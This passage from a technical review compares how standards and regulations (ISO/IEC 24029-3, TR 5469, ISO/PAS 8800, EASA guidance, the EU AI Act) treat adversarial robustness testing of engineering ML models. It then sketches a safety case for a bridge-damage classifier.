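1. Define and document the intended domain of use and the unusual conditions to assess.
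2. Choose measures and thresholds before the assessment, and justify the thresholds in writing.
3. Measure the effect of each perturbation separately where possible, then test meaningful combinations.
4. Collect representative data regularly once the network is in use, and check it against the same thresholds.

The draft does not require an adversarial test. It says only that adversarial robustness "can" be measured by the misclassification rate under a fixed maximum perturbation, and gives the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent as examples of suitable attacks. A developer could therefore follow the draft without running an attack, or could run only the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack that often misses harmful inputs. The passage does not mention a random baseline or an attack adapted to the model's defences. The misclassification measure also doesn't directly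 fit regression, since a model that predicts strength has no misclassification rate until someone defines what counts as a failed prediction.

The rule on thresholds is the draft's most useful safeguard, because it stops developers from choosing a pass mark after seeing the result. But developers who set no threshold at the start are allowed to set one during design, based on the model's baseline performance, so they can choose one they already expect the model to meet.

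One method in the draft counts a network as robust if its performance drops by less than the threshold. If the threshold is 5 percentage points, a damage detector whose accuracy falls from 99% to 93% fails, while one whose accuracy falls from 70% to 66% passes, even though it is wrong far more often both with and without perturbation. Owners should limit the drop and also require a minimum performance under perturbation.

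The draft also suggests that low entropy, meaning the network is confident in its predictions, indicates robustness. For two labels, a 50–50 prediction has an entropy of 1 bit and a 99–1 prediction has 0.08 bits. But entropy is the same whether the confident answer is right or wrong. Champneys and colleagues trained their altering network to make the classifier give a high probability to the wrong label, so low entropy would not have been evidence of robustness to their attack.

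### Functional safety

Functional safety is the part of a system's safety that depends on its control and protection functions working correctly. The main ISO/IEC document on learned models in functional safety is TR 5469, a technical report that provides information and possible solutions but sets no requirements. ISO/IEC published the original edition in January 2024, and it was still current in August 2026. India has adopted the report without changes as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

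TR 5469 separates attacks that break the software, such as a buffer overflow, from inputs that make a model give a wrong answer while the software runs normally. Existing security standards cover the first kind but, according to the report, are insufficient for the second. It advises developers to evaluate how an attack would affect safety before choosing countermeasures, taking into account the sensors, the preprocessing, and the possible attackers and victims. Leaving out the protection may be acceptable if an attack could harm only the attackers.

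This is a sensible way to decide how much testing a model needs. A wrong delay forecast and a missed crack may come from equally fragile models, but only the missed crack is likely to injure anyone. The report assesses the likelihood of attacks less carefully. It argues that practical use of adversarial examples seems "very likely" because they generally transfer well between models. The evidence described earlier is more mixed, since attacks transferred well between engine models but mostly failed on commercial cars.

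The report's advice on testing defences is stronger than that in the draft of Part 3. It notes that two published defences failed in some scenarios, and it recommends using expectation over transformation, an attack that averages gradients over many random transformations, to test defences that transform the input. Tramèr and colleagues defeated ME-Net in much the same way. The report also warns that properties that protect against attacks can conflict with those needed for functional safety. The retraining discussed earlier, which makes a detector miss light damage, would be an example.

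Accuracy is "not generally enough" to ensure safety, according to the report. It recommends starting from an analysis of hazards and asking four questions about the test data:

- Does every hazardous scenario have data?
- Does the data cover the reasonable variations of each scenario?
- Is there enough data, and is it diverse enough?
- Do the results stay stable when the inputs vary in expected ways?

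An adversarial test can help with the last question if the perturbation budget matches the expected variation, but it can't reveal that the dataset has no records of a cracked bridge in frost.

The TS 22440 series, a set of technical specifications with requirements, is in preparation. The project page *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* from DIN, the German standards body, describes Part 1 as requirements to use alongside existing functional safety standards. The proposal published by BSI, the British standards body, adds general considerations on how security threats can affect safety. According to ISO/IEC, the comment period on the draft of Part 3, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026.

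### Road vehicles and aviation

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, applies to AI in safety-related electrical and electronic systems in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. It is a Publicly Available Specification, which ISO can publish faster than a full International Standard. ISO published the first edition in December 2024 and had marked it for revision by June 2026.

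The specification's introduction explains that uses of AI vary too widely, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements to guarantee an acceptably low risk. Each project therefore has to make its own argument that its AI is safe. This rules out a single limit on attack success rate for all vehicles. Two manufacturers could also follow the specification and use quite different tests, so a buyer comparing them would have to read both safety arguments.

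The specification covers more than cameras and automated driving. It gives the example of an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise performance, a system it covers but an older standard does not. Such a unit is closer to the prediction models used in plants than a sign detector is.

In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning. The paper is non-binding guidance for systems that assist people or work with them. Under this guidance, applicants should verify that a trained model is stable across the conditions they designed it for and robust in adverse conditions. They should also identify security threats specific to machine learning that could affect safety. An adversarial test could provide evidence for either objective, but the paper sets no general perturbation budget or attack success rate.

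The 2025 taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues at NIST gives engineers common names for attacks, attackers' knowledge and defences. It is voluntary and sets no pass/fail criteria for prediction models, but engineers can use it to write a threat model.

### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets binding requirements for high-risk AI systems. These systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use and, where appropriate, have measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including poisoning and adversarial examples.

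The article does not prescribe an adversarial test, but without one a provider would find it hard to show that such measures work. Article 9 of the Act separately requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand. Providers again choose the numbers, which must suit the system's purpose.

Whether an engineering model counts as high-risk depends on its use. The 2024 text lists safety components used in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in supplying water, gas, heating and electricity. It also covers safety components of certain regulated products, such as lifts and pressure equipment, if the product needs an independent conformity assessment.

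A model that monitors water pressure to prevent a dangerous failure would probably qualify, but one that only detects cyberattacks would not, because the Act's recitals exclude components used solely for cybersecurity. Models that predict concrete strength or project delay are not on the list in themselves. A helmet camera might qualify under a separate entry on employment if the employer uses it to monitor and evaluate individual workers. The bridge-damage classifier is a harder case, and the answer could depend on whether it can close the road or only helps an engineer schedule inspections.

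A 2026 amendment postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for regulated products. The European Commission had proposed a delay because the supporting standards were late.

Those supporting documents are called harmonised standards. If a provider follows one whose reference appears in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Publication by ISO or a European standards body does not by itself create this presumption. CEN-CENELEC, the European standards bodies, adopted Part 1 of the 24029 series as a technical report in December 2023, and their AI committee worked jointly on Part 2, but neither step makes the document a harmonised standard.

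None of the documents above is a structural design code or a construction-safety rule. A bridge owner who wants a classifier to replace some inspections has to check whether the codes and inspection rules for that bridge allow it, even if the classifier meets Article 15.

### Tests, pass marks and budgets compared

| Document | Legal force | Requires adversarial tests? | Sets a pass mark? | Who chooses the budget? |
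|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Voluntary standard | No, it covers proofs | No | The developer |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Draft | No, they are an option | No, but the organisation must set one beforehand | The organisation |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Information only | No, but it advises evaluating attacks' effect on safety | No | The developer, guided by the hazards |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary specification | Its introduction names no specific test | No universal one | The project |
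| EASA concept paper (2024) | Guidance | Not by name, but robustness needs verification | No | The applicant |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Binding for high-risk systems | Not by name | No, only an "appropriate" level | The provider |
| NIST taxonomy | Voluntary reference | No | No | The tester |

A universal pass mark would make little sense, because a budget of 0.1 standard deviations could be trivial for one sensor and impossible for another. But if developers set their own test conditions, their choices can determine whether a model passes. In the earlier example of five concrete batches, the attack success rate was 20% at a budget of 0.05 and 60% at 0.10. With a pass mark of 25%, the same model passes at the smaller budget and fails at the larger one. A statement that the model "passed a robustness test" is therefore of little use to a buyer without the budget, the pass mark and the reasons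 for both.

### A safety case for a bridge-damage classifier

A safety case is a structured way to give those reasons. It consists of a claim about a system in a particular use, evidence for that claim, and an argument that explains why the evidence supports it. Engineers usually divide the main claim into smaller ones that they can support separately.

The owner of the hypothetical bridge from the discussion of failure rates wants to claim that, with routine inspections continuing, an undetected crack will cause a break less than once in 10 million years. Based on the earlier figures, the classifier can miss at most 1% of serious cracks if that claim is to hold.

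| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption to check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The classifier misses at most 1% of serious cracks in ordinary use | 300 representative damaged cases without a miss | The cases are independent and resemble real cracks on this bridge |
| 2. Sensor errors within tolerance cannot hide a serious crack | Adversarial test or robustness certificate | The budget covers the real errors, and the search is strong |
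| 3. The software detects larger sensor faults | Trials with disconnected, frozen and swapped sensors | The trials include the faults that occur in service |
| 4. Nobody can alter the readings unnoticed | Security review and attempted break-ins | The review includes employees and contractors |
| 5. Inspections find at least 90% of the cracks that the classifier misses | Inspection trials on known cracks | Inspectors do not rely on the classifier's label |
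| 6. The bridge runs the version that the engineers tested | File checks and a record of updates | The check includes the preprocessing software |

The adversarial test belongs under sub-claim 2. If each standardised reading can be off by up to 0.05, the tester takes 300 records that the classifier correctly labels "damaged" and searches for changes within that limit that switch the label to "undamaged".

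If the search finds such a change for six records, sub-claim 2 is false as written. The main claim may still be true, because errors in service might almost never combine that way. The owner could replace sub-claim 2 with the weaker claim that sensor errors *rarely* hide a crack, and support it by measuring the errors and sampling from them. Reducing the budget until the six failures disappear would be wrong unless the owner also installs better sensors.

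If the search finds nothing in 300 independent records, the owner can claim with 95% confidence that the same search would succeed on fewer than about 1% of similar records. The share of records with a harmful change nearby could be larger, because a search can miss some. Let v be the share of vulnerable records and s the share of those in which the search finds the failure. The result then supports

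v × s < 1%, so v < 1% / s.

With s = 0.5, up to 2% of records could be vulnerable. The tester can estimate s by running a formal verifier on a sample of records and counting how many of its counterexamples the search also finds. If the verifier reaches a result for every record, the owner can use its proofs for those records instead, but still has to argue that future records will be similar.

A failure may also come from the sensors rather than the classifier. Suppose, in a simplified case with one reading, that the true value is 0 for an intact bridge and 0.08 for one with a small crack. If the sensor can be off by up to 0.05, the intact bridge can read as high as 0.05 and the cracked one as low as 0.03. A reading of 0.04 could come from either, so no classifier can always be right. Retraining will not help with this propagated input error, so the owner needs a sensor with an error below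 0.04 or a second measurement, or must limit the claim to larger cracks.

A perfect result for sub-claim 2 would not support the others. The test starts from damaged records that the classifier already labels correctly, so it provides no evidence about cracks the classifier misses without any perturbation. The replayed recording also falls far outside the budget, and only the security evidence covers it.

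Sub-claims 1 and 5 can also fail together if inspectors spend less time on a bridge that the classifier labels "undamaged". The owner could hide the label from inspectors during routine visits, or measure how often inspectors find known cracks when the label is wrong.

The case needs an update whenever one of its assumptions changes. Replacing an accelerometer changes the error budget, and retraining the classifier invalidates the old attack results. Resurfacing the deck adds mass and changes the vibration, so even an unchanged classifier would need new records from the bridge.
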